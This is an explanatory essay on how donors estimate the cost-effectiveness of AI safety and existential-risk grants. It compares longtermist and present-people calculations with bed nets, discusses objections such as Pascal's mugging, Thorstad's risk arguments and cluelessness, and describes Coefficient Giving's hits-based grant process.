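*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) assumes that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. That allows for at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. This assumes that a future life is equal in value to a present one, and that creating a good life is a benefit in the same way as saving one.

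Bostrom then considered a future in which minds run on computers and spread through space, which he thought could contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct and calculated that the expected value of reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was a hundred billion times a billion lives. His inputs multiply to a figure ten billion times larger, but the error doesn't affect his argument because either number far exceeds any ordinary benefit. He concluded that people who want to help humanity as a whole should generally try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called "maxipok".

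Greaves and MacAskill used the same reasoning to defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. To avoid relying entirely on space settlement or digital minds, they used three estimates of the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate is 10²⁴. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸, which would follow from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity spreads through the solar system. For their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, they assumed that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years.

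For AI, they noted that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1–10%, but they used 0.1% to be highly conservative. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives an absolute reduction of 0.001%. They made similar calculations for the remaining asteroid search and for pandemics, where they supposed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction by 1%. The table shows the expected number of lives per $100 in each case.

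| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Greaves and MacAskill compared these figures with bed nets, which at the time saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. All three projects do better than nets on the main and low estimates, but only AI safety does on the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

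Their AI figures are less favourable when the donor counts only people alive now. A reduction in risk of one part in 100,000 would save 82,000 of today's 8.2 billion people in expectation, at about $12,200 each, more than twice the cost of saving a life with bed nets. On these inputs, the case therefore depends on counting future people. If the risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost would fall to about $1,200 per life and the case would no longer depend on them.

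If the invented example also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the $10 million grant would save an expected 50 million lives at 20 cents each. Even if the grant were ten times less effective, each life would cost $2, so an error that reversed the ranking before would no longer do so. Critics dispute both the population figures and the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes.

### Arguments that need only present people

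In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use the cost-benefit test that US agencies already apply to safety rules. They leave future generations out of their main argument. They point out that many people don't think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and that a government that did think so might have to impose extreme costs on its living citizens for tiny reductions in risk.

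They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

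Shulman and Thornley list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money is for biosecurity, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety and governance would take at most about $10 billion. They estimate that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to the United States:

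1. If a catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, a cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

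The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, would justify the spending. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the number easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

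The package could pass the government's test and still fail a donor's. If we count lives worldwide, cutting the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves five million expected lives, at $80,000 each. With the larger cut of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 each. Both are excellent value for a government that would pay $7 million to save one of its citizens, but poor value for a donor who could save a life with bed nets for $5,500. However, Shulman and Thornley expect the best measures in the package to do much better than the package as a whole, and a donor could fund only those.

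In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) also started with the value US agencies put on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). He compared this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity to avoid the disease.

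In his model, people choose how much of their income to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. His baseline inputs are:

- The risk is 1% and the catastrophe, if it comes, happens in ten years.
- No amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption.
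- Future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best share averaged 8.1%. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mainly those with a low risk or ineffective spending.

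The March 2025 version seems to undercount costs by comparing the benefit of protection with one year's spending instead of ten. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, but Jones values the removal of all the avoidable risk at only 0.6 of a year's GDP. People in the model would be paying more than twice what the protection is worth to them.

In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile if the value of the avoidable risk multiplied by a measure of the spending's effectiveness exceeds 1. In his baseline, the product is 3. Counting all ten years of costs would reduce it to 0.3, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. A 5% risk would then raise it to 1.5. Jones's argument that people should pay for protection out of self-interest may therefore still be right, but only if the risk is larger, or the spending more effective, than in his baseline.

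### How funders estimate the change in risk

Surveys can help estimate the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. But Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording moved machine-learning researchers' answers by implausible amounts. Ord instead reached his 10% estimate by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe.

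A survey about the size of the risk doesn't measure how much of it a particular grant would remove. Funders have to judge that for themselves, and they can make their judgements comparable by expressing them as a cost per basis point. An online forum post, *prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, does the underlying calculation for nuclear war. It assumes that war has a 40% chance of happening within a century, that it would kill five billion people on average, and that $25 billion would cut the risk by 1%. The absolute reduction is then 0.4 percentage points, or 40 basis points, so each basis point costs about $625 million and each life saved costs $1,250. The $25 billion figure is carried over from estimates for biological risks.

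A funder can compare such a price with the cheapest alternative. A comment under the same post put the break-even point with GiveWell's top charities at $234 billion per percentage point, which implies a cost of about $3,000 per life saved. Using GiveWell's more recent figure of $5,500 and a population of 8.2 billion, the break-even price is about $450 billion per percentage point, or $4.5 billion per basis point.

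The next table puts the estimates on this scale, counting only people alive now. The calculations use each work's own inputs, and the row for Jones assumes that American spending would protect the whole world.

| Estimate | Cost per basis point | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post: nuclear war | $0.6 billion | $1,250 |
| Invented example | $2 billion | $2,400 |
| **Break-even with bed nets** | **$4.5 billion** | **$5,500** |
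| Greaves and MacAskill: AI safety | $10 billion | $12,200 |
| Shulman and Thornley: package, preferred estimate | $8 billion | $16,000 |
| Invented example, ten times less effective | $20 billion | $24,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley: package, cautious estimate | $40 billion | $80,000 |
| Jones: AI, baseline | about $1.1 trillion | about $1.4 million |

These prices are for very different projects and amounts of money, so they don't show that nuclear work is a better buy than AI safety. Jones describes what happens when a country spends a whole year's output, by which point it would have used up the cheapest opportunities. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately assumed a low risk. Still, a donor looking for a typical price would find estimates that differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

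Coefficient Giving says it cannot calculate expected value precisely and often lacks the data for confident forecasts. Its staff approximate expected value by considering how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if badly misguided. They also forecast the odds of success and track how those forecasts turn out. They then compare the grant with a funding bar, the lowest expected return Coefficient will accept. If a funder set its bar at the expected return of bed nets, a $10 million grant would have to reduce risk by about 0.002 basis points to meet it.

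Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. It therefore sometimes prefers a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value. Excess optimism matters most for grants near the funding bar, where a modest amount is enough to change the decision.

When a donor counts only present people, the least certain input is how much risk the money removes. A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill less than twice as many people as one that kills five billion. Expert estimates of the risk from AI mostly fall between 1% and 10%, a tenfold range. But Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion can remove 1% of the risk from AI, while on Jones's baseline the same 1% would cost about $1.1 trillion, roughly a thousand times as much. Neither figure comes from a study of past spending.

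When a donor counts future people as well, the largest source of variation is how many of them there will be. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of that number differ by a factor of ten billion, and the most populous scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives. This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison with bed nets, because even on their restricted estimate, AI safety has the higher expected impact unless they have overstated the effect of the money by a factor of about 4,000 or the work makes a catastrophe more likely.

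## Where the expected-value argument is disputed

Critics distrust the expected-value argument because it might justify almost anything. Once the calculation includes future people, its conclusion can stay the same even if the estimate of what the money achieves is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells it as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer has an expected value of 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth only one happy day to him, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

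*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines what philosophers call fanaticism as the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize is better than any guaranteed good. In its main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running human minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. A donor who maximises expected value should fund it even if the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰.

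Real donors can end up in a similar position. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the number of future beings, $100 for AI safety saves a trillion expected lives. A project ten trillion times less effective would still do four times better than bed nets, so a donor who relied on that estimate could hardly refuse any proposal with a conceivable link to human survival. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

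Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks the alternatives are worse. He doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities, since subjects in one experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how a series of sensible choices can lead to a fanatical one. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

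To avoid this result, she must either refuse, at some point, a vastly larger prize because it is very slightly less likely, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

She could justify refusing by setting an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. Wilkinson objects that the value of another billion good lives would then depend on how many good lives there had already been, so a donor might need to study ancient Egypt before choosing between two grants that can't affect it. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), Russell is not persuaded by Beckstead and Thomas's version of this argument or by a related one of Wilkinson's, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism.

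AI safety donors have a simpler reply. They say their case isn't a Pascal's mugging, because many of them put the risk from AI at several percent. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares the case for such causes to the case for voting, which people accept even though one vote rarely decides an election. The donors are right about the risk, but a single grant changes it very little. The invented $10 million grant in the worked example changed the odds of catastrophe by one in two million, which is still five billion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

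A donor could decide to ignore any chance below one in a million. That would rule out the $10 million grant but allow a programme of 100 such grants, which together would change the odds by one in 20,000. The decision would then depend on how the donor groups the grants, which seems hard to justify. According to a *Summary* of her paper, Petra Kosonen also argues that ignoring small probabilities would not defeat the case for focusing on the far future.

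Pascal's mugging therefore does little to weaken an argument based on a risk of several percent and the lives of people alive today. It is a serious problem for an argument that works only when the donor multiplies by 10²⁴ future lives, and that argument can be fully defended only by accepting fanaticism.

### Discounting rough estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who multiply several guesses together and treat the product as the value of a donation. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If she takes the guess literally, she should let the child drown and fund the research. This reasoning would also give charities an incentive to hide their results, because a charity with a high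 theoretical estimate could only lose by publishing worse figures.

His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the donor believed before seeing the estimate. The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers in a similar way, in effect adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 to each beer's real ones. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores only 3.78, while one with 100 five-star reviews scores 4.88.

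For charities, GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the adjusted estimate is an average of the two, weighted by the inverse of their variances. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean. The formula is:

*adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)*

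Suppose a donor expects a typical project to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a variance of 1. An analyst estimates that one project does 100 units per dollar, with an error variance of 99. The adjusted estimate is (1 + 100/99) ÷ (1 + 1/99), or 1.99. The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the estimate.

| Estimate | Error variance | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
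|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1% | 1.99 |
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 3 |

A fairly reliable estimate of 5 is thus worth more than a very rough estimate of 100.

Karnofsky used the same formula against Pascal's mugger. He supposed that the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1, and that the mugger's claim of *X* has an error as large as *X*. The adjusted value is then *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). The mugger therefore weakens his case by promising more, since a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

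Choosing the highest of many estimates makes the problem worse. Suppose ten projects each do exactly 1 unit of good, and an analyst estimates each with a standard error of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest will be about 2.5 on average. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that Karnofsky's post addresses the same difficulty without mentioning the curse directly.

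The adjustment's main weakness is that a donor has to choose the prior. BeerAdvocate can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows the average good done by a charity, or whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities, or charities in general. The right comparison for an AI alignment laboratory is even less clear.

The adjustment also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the example above, the donor's assumptions imply that she would almost never see an estimate as high as 100, which is about ten standard deviations above what she expected. If she did see one, she might reasonably conclude that her prior was wrong. Karnofsky noted that the same method works on logarithms, which suits projects that differ by factors of ten or more. Suppose the donor's prior has a median of 1, the estimate is 100, and each has a standard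 deviation of one factor of ten. The adjusted median is then 10, and the mean is about 38 because a few very high values pull it up. With that prior, a project with a high estimate can keep most of its appeal after the adjustment.

Karnofsky trusted his intuitions more than this framework. By 2016 he was willing to make AI a major priority on evidence he called thin. Coefficient Giving is still wary of optimism in its own models, but it says uncertainty doesn't always mean a project is worth less than the estimate. It is also cautious because failed high-risk bets have costs.

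A donor should discount a rough estimate more than a reliable one. If a calculation based on guesses makes AI safety look 4,000 times better than bed nets, the donor shouldn't believe that figure, but no formula can determine how much of the advantage is real.

### If the risk stays high

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the intuitive view that preventing extinction matters more when extinction is more likely. His argument is compatible with donors maximising expected value and counting future people fully.

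Suppose each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and the risk of extinction in every century is *r*. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is the sum:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If a donor removes all of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged, every term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − *r*). The total becomes *v* ÷ *r*, a gain of *v* whatever the level of risk.

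| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value without this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | 5*v* | *v* |
| 1% | 99*v* | 100*v* | *v* |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | 1,000*v* | *v* |

Halving this century's risk is worth half of *v*, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger should therefore value that percentage point less, because in their view humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit much.

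This greatly weakens the case based on future people. Suppose a century of survival means 10 billion lives and the risk is 20% in every century. In Thorstad's model, the reduction of 0.001 percentage points that Greaves and MacAskill expected from $1 billion is worth 500,000 lives, or $2,000 per life. They used a figure of $4,000 per life for bed nets, so AI safety is still twice as cost-effective, compared with 4,000 times on their restricted estimate.

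Thorstad tested several ways to restore the higher value. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth 100*v*, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth only 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. In the original model, even lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of *v*.

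The best reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a lower level, at which the remaining future is worth *S*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth:

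*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹*S*

The first part can never exceed *v*. The second can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, which is 0.1*v* if the risk never falls.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
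|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares a short period of danger to a weekend when you have a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily to survive the weekend makes sense if a long life follows. But if the danger lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and it would be better to enjoy the time you have.

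Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a sharp fall in risk unconvincing. Humanity may become wiser and more united, but a country with 5% of the world's population would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk if it acted for everyone, a large increase but much smaller than the argument requires. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model assumes societies will spend the right amount on safety, and that it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction fear new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

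He leaves aside the possibility that matters most to AI donors, that AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom has suggested, for example, that a single AI-enabled authority might manage all later risks. If advanced AI is both the greatest danger and a way to control later dangers, the dangerous period could be short. But donors also have to believe that the risk will stay very low for thousands of years afterwards.

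A donor doesn't need to be sure that the risk will fall. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to a two-century dangerous period followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% per century. The cut from 20% to 18% is then worth about 1.7*v*, or 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years, and argues that even a constant risk could be much lower than critics assume.

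Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors lowers the value of this work further, perhaps enough to threaten the case for it. He acknowledges that his objection doesn't apply to grants that donors can justify by the benefits to people alive today. But a donor whose case relies on benefits to future people has to defend a forecast about how safe the world will be long after AI arrives.

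### Effects that no one can foresee

The calculations so far assume that a donor knows whether a grant makes a catastrophe more or less likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves questioned how much anyone can know about an action's long-run effects, five years before she and MacAskill published their defence of strong longtermism. Almost anything a person does changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born for centuries afterwards. If you help someone across the road, you might cause the birth of a future tyrant, but you are just as likely to prevent one. Greaves thought such possibilities cancel out and shouldn't affect the decision.

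Hilary Greaves was more worried about cases where there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them, which she called complex cluelessness. Saving children from malaria affects the size of the population, which in turn affects economic growth, the environment and politics. Some of these effects may be good and others bad. Together they could matter more than the lives saved, and a donor has no reason to assume that they cancel out.

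The same problem affects AI safety. Suppose the invented $10 million grant has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one in two million and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, perhaps because it helps a company build dangerous systems sooner. Counting only present people, the grant saves an expected 820 lives, at about $12,200 each. If the chances are even, the expected number saved is zero, and if they are reversed, the grant causes an expected 820 deaths. Bostrom uses the term "crucial considerations" for facts that could reverse a judgement in this way. A donor who can say only that the chance of helping is between 40% and 60% can't tell whether the grant is worth making. Wilkinson notes that some theories of choice with imprecise probabilities do not rank the options in such cases.

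Defenders reply that extinction is unusually predictable in one respect, because its effects are permanent, while later events will erase most changes a donor makes. Christian Tarsney modelled this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In his model, an action can make civilisation more likely to survive, but in every later year there is some chance that another event cancels the difference, such as a catastrophe that would destroy civilisation anyway. The further ahead the donor looks, the less likely it is that the action still matters.

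If the chance of such an event is 1% a year, the difference lasts 100 years on average. At 0.01% a year, it lasts 10,000 years, which makes the action about 100 times as valuable if civilisation stays the same size. Tarsney also considered a future in which humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, so that the settled volume, and perhaps its value, grows with the cube of time. In the simplest version of that case, the same change in the yearly chance makes the action about 100 million times as valuable. A small probability of rapid expansion and very low later risk can therefore account for most of the action's expected value. Thorstad doubts that such expansion is likely, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

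Tarsney found that the case for focusing on the far future is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. On some plausible assumptions, though, the case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A donor who uses expected value to answer the objection that the far future is hard to predict may therefore have to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh a much more certain benefit.

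Cluelessness about long-run effects is not a reason to prefer bed nets to work on transformative technology, because the long-run effects of bed nets are just as hard to foresee. A donor could judge both causes only by effects that can be foreseen with some confidence, but the comparison would then be based on people alive today.

### Dividing the budget among worldviews

Donors have to give their money away before philosophers settle these disputes. Coefficient Giving responds with what it calls worldview diversification, dividing its resources among several approaches to doing good that are based on different moral and factual beliefs. One worldview might give great weight to future generations, another might consider only people alive now, and another might include animals. Coefficient's similar commitments to AI safety and to GiveWell in 2026 would be hard to explain if it put all its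 money into the cause with the highest estimated value.

The practice keeps a donor from committing all their money on the basis of one disputed answer. How much expected value it gives up depends on how confident the donor is in each worldview. Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks there is a 99% chance that only present people matter and a 1% chance that future people matter too. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety and bed nets, with their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, and assumes that neither cause runs out of good projects.

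| Use of $100 million | Lives saved if only present people count | Lives saved if future people count | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to bed nets | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Half to each | 16,600 | 50 million | 517,000 |
| All to AI safety | 8,200 | 100 million | 1 million |

A strict maximiser would give everything to AI safety, despite being 99% sure that bed nets would save three times as many of the people who matter. Splitting the money equally would lose almost half of the expected value. The maximiser would start funding nets only after the return on AI safety had fallen by a factor of about 40. Diminishing returns can give even a maximiser a reason to split the budget, but not necessarily equally.

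Beckstead and Thomas describe the general problem. A theory is reckless if it ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. People who handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and who give any credence at all to such a theory, must be reckless themselves, because the theory with the highest stakes determines their decision, as in Pascal's mugging. Worldview diversification prevents this by giving each worldview a share of the money, so that the one with the largest numbers doesn't get all of it. It also avoids having to compare a life under one moral theory with a life under another, a comparison on which the last column of the table depends.

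A drawback of diversifying across worldviews is that expected value no longer determines how much each worldview receives. The donor can still use it to choose among AI safety grants, or among health charities, but has to set each worldview's share by judgement. Of two donors with the same beliefs, one could give AI safety 10% of the budget and the other 90%, and both would be diversifying.

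## How grants are chosen when results cannot be tested beforehand

Funders choosing AI safety projects have no trial results to go on, so they judge the people, the plan and the size of the possible success. They differ mainly in who judges. Some rely on specialist staff, some on a panel whose opinions a computer combines, and some on one person with a budget.

### From candidate to decision

Coefficient Giving's method goes back to an essay on hits-based giving that Karnofsky wrote in 2016, when the organization was called Open Philanthropy. He was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if the possible success was large enough. Coefficient Giving has since rewritten the essay. The steps below combine the two versions and follow an imaginary laboratory that wants $2 million to study a neglected alignment problem.

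Staff look for candidates through people they trust. Karnofsky wanted each cause to have an employee who knew its research, organisations and people well, or who worked closely with someone who did. A funder with only shallow knowledge struggles to find good grants, because if an exciting project already has other backers, another grant adds little, and if it has none, other funders may have had good reasons to turn it down. Karnofsky therefore advised hesitating over any project that looked like a natural fit for another funder.

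The staff then consider who will do the work. Coefficient says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results, though it gives no figures. It looks for a record of good execution or insight even when the approach is new. Such a record is harder to find in a young field, where the staff may have to judge a new laboratory only by what its founders did elsewhere.

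The plan needs a clear goal, but it doesn't need strong evidence behind it. Coefficient turns a project down if its staff aren't sure what success would look like. The imaginary laboratory could promise a method for detecting deception in a particular set of models, but a promise to make AI safe would be too vague.

Next, the staff imagine the best and worst plausible cases. Karnofsky thought the best case mattered a great deal because successes are rare. Suppose the laboratory and a rival each have a 5% chance of reaching their goals. The laboratory's success would do 100 times as much good as the same money spent at the funding bar, while the rival's would do ten times as much. The laboratory's expected return is then five times the bar, and the rival's is half the bar. The staff use the worst case, such as a discovery that speeds up dangerous AI, to decide how cautious to be.

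The employee investigating the grant also forecasts the odds of success, and Coefficient tracks these forecasts over time. If an investigator gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about ten should happen. If only three do, the investigator has probably been too optimistic. Forecasts work best for events that people can check within a few years, such as the laboratory hiring five researchers. An investigator could predict all such events correctly and still be wrong that the research makes a catastrophe less likely.

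A funding bar, the minimum return expected of a grant, makes decisions easier when estimates are very uncertain. An investigator who can't tell whether a laboratory would return three or eight times the bar can still recommend funding it, because either figure is high enough.

In 2016, Karnofsky and Tuna approved grants, but they wanted the person who knew most about each cause to make most of the decisions. They questioned staff closely on the weakest arguments without asking them to explain everything, and planned to ask less as trust grew. Coefficient still requires senior leadership to approve most grants. Experienced staff can approve some grants themselves when the possible benefit is high, and one grant took three days from proposal to approval.

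### Why Coefficient doesn't require consensus

Karnofsky thought a compromise among many people would usually be reasonable but rarely produce an extraordinary success. Suppose three reviewers compare two projects. All three expect the conventional project to return twice the funder's minimum. One expects the strange project to return 30 times the minimum, and the other two expect it to achieve nothing. A majority would choose the conventional project, even though the reviewers' average estimate for the strange one is ten times the minimum.

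A funder that always follows its most enthusiastic reviewer will fund many projects that are worse than they look, because the optimizer's curse applies to choosing among several opinions of one project as well as to choosing among estimates of several projects.

Karnofsky knew the approach could go wrong in this way. He expected outsiders to see many of his best grants as poor decisions based on speculation and thin evidence, and he accepted that such criticism would sometimes be right. To guard against arrogance, he wanted staff to admit their doubts, study the case against their own ideas and keep to ordinary ethics. These habits may well improve decisions, but they don't help an outsider tell a future success from a mistake.

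### What changed after 2016

The newer version keeps the main argument but adds several checks.

| | Karnofsky's essay (2016) | Coefficient's newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results | Many failures for each success | Some grants achieve nothing, many do about as well as expected, and a few do far better |
| The plan | No strong evidence needed | No strong evidence needed, but clear goals and recognisable outputs |
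| The people | Strong leaders, with few or no conditions on the money | Strong track records |
| Forecasts | Staff state their uncertainties | Staff also forecast the odds of success and track the results |
| Funding bar | Not mentioned | Used to settle uncertain decisions |
| Approval | Karnofsky and Tuna | Senior leadership, with some decisions left to experienced staff |

The first row shows the largest change. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy was likely to fail, while Coefficient now expects many of its grants to perform roughly as planned. It still thinks a few successes will account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

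Coefficient also left out some of Karnofsky's more provocative principles, without saying why. He had written that staff shouldn't expect to justify every grant fully in writing, because that expectation would lead them to avoid projects that were hard to explain. He had also argued against putting "extremely high weight" on avoiding conflicts of interest and intellectual bubbles. The new checks make sense for an organisation that now commits hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety and can't have two people examine everything.

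### A portfolio of twenty grants

Suppose a funder makes twenty grants of $1 million each. Eighteen achieve nothing, one does as much good as a grant at the funding bar (a return of 1x), and one returns 50x. The average is (1 + 50) ÷ 20, or 2.55x, so the portfolio does much better than the bar even though 90% of the grants failed. If the most successful grant had returned nothing, the average would be 0.05x. That grant would have to return 19x for the portfolio to match the bar.

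A funder with good judgement could easily have no such success. If each grant has a 5% chance of success, the chance of no successes in twenty grants is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table compares this funder with one whose grants are half as likely to succeed.

| Hits in twenty grants | 5% chance per grant | 2.5% chance per grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% |
| One | 38% | 31% |
| Two or more | 26% | 9% |

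The better funder's hits are worth twice as much on average, but a record of twenty grants is weak evidence of which funder is better, because either could easily have one hit or none. Even the better funder would need 59 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one hit.

These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. If all twenty depend on the same theory about how AI becomes dangerous, they could all fail together. In the extreme case, every grant succeeds if the theory is right and fails if it is wrong, so if the theory has a 5% chance of being right, the chance of no hits is 95%. A funder can lower this risk by backing people who disagree with each other.

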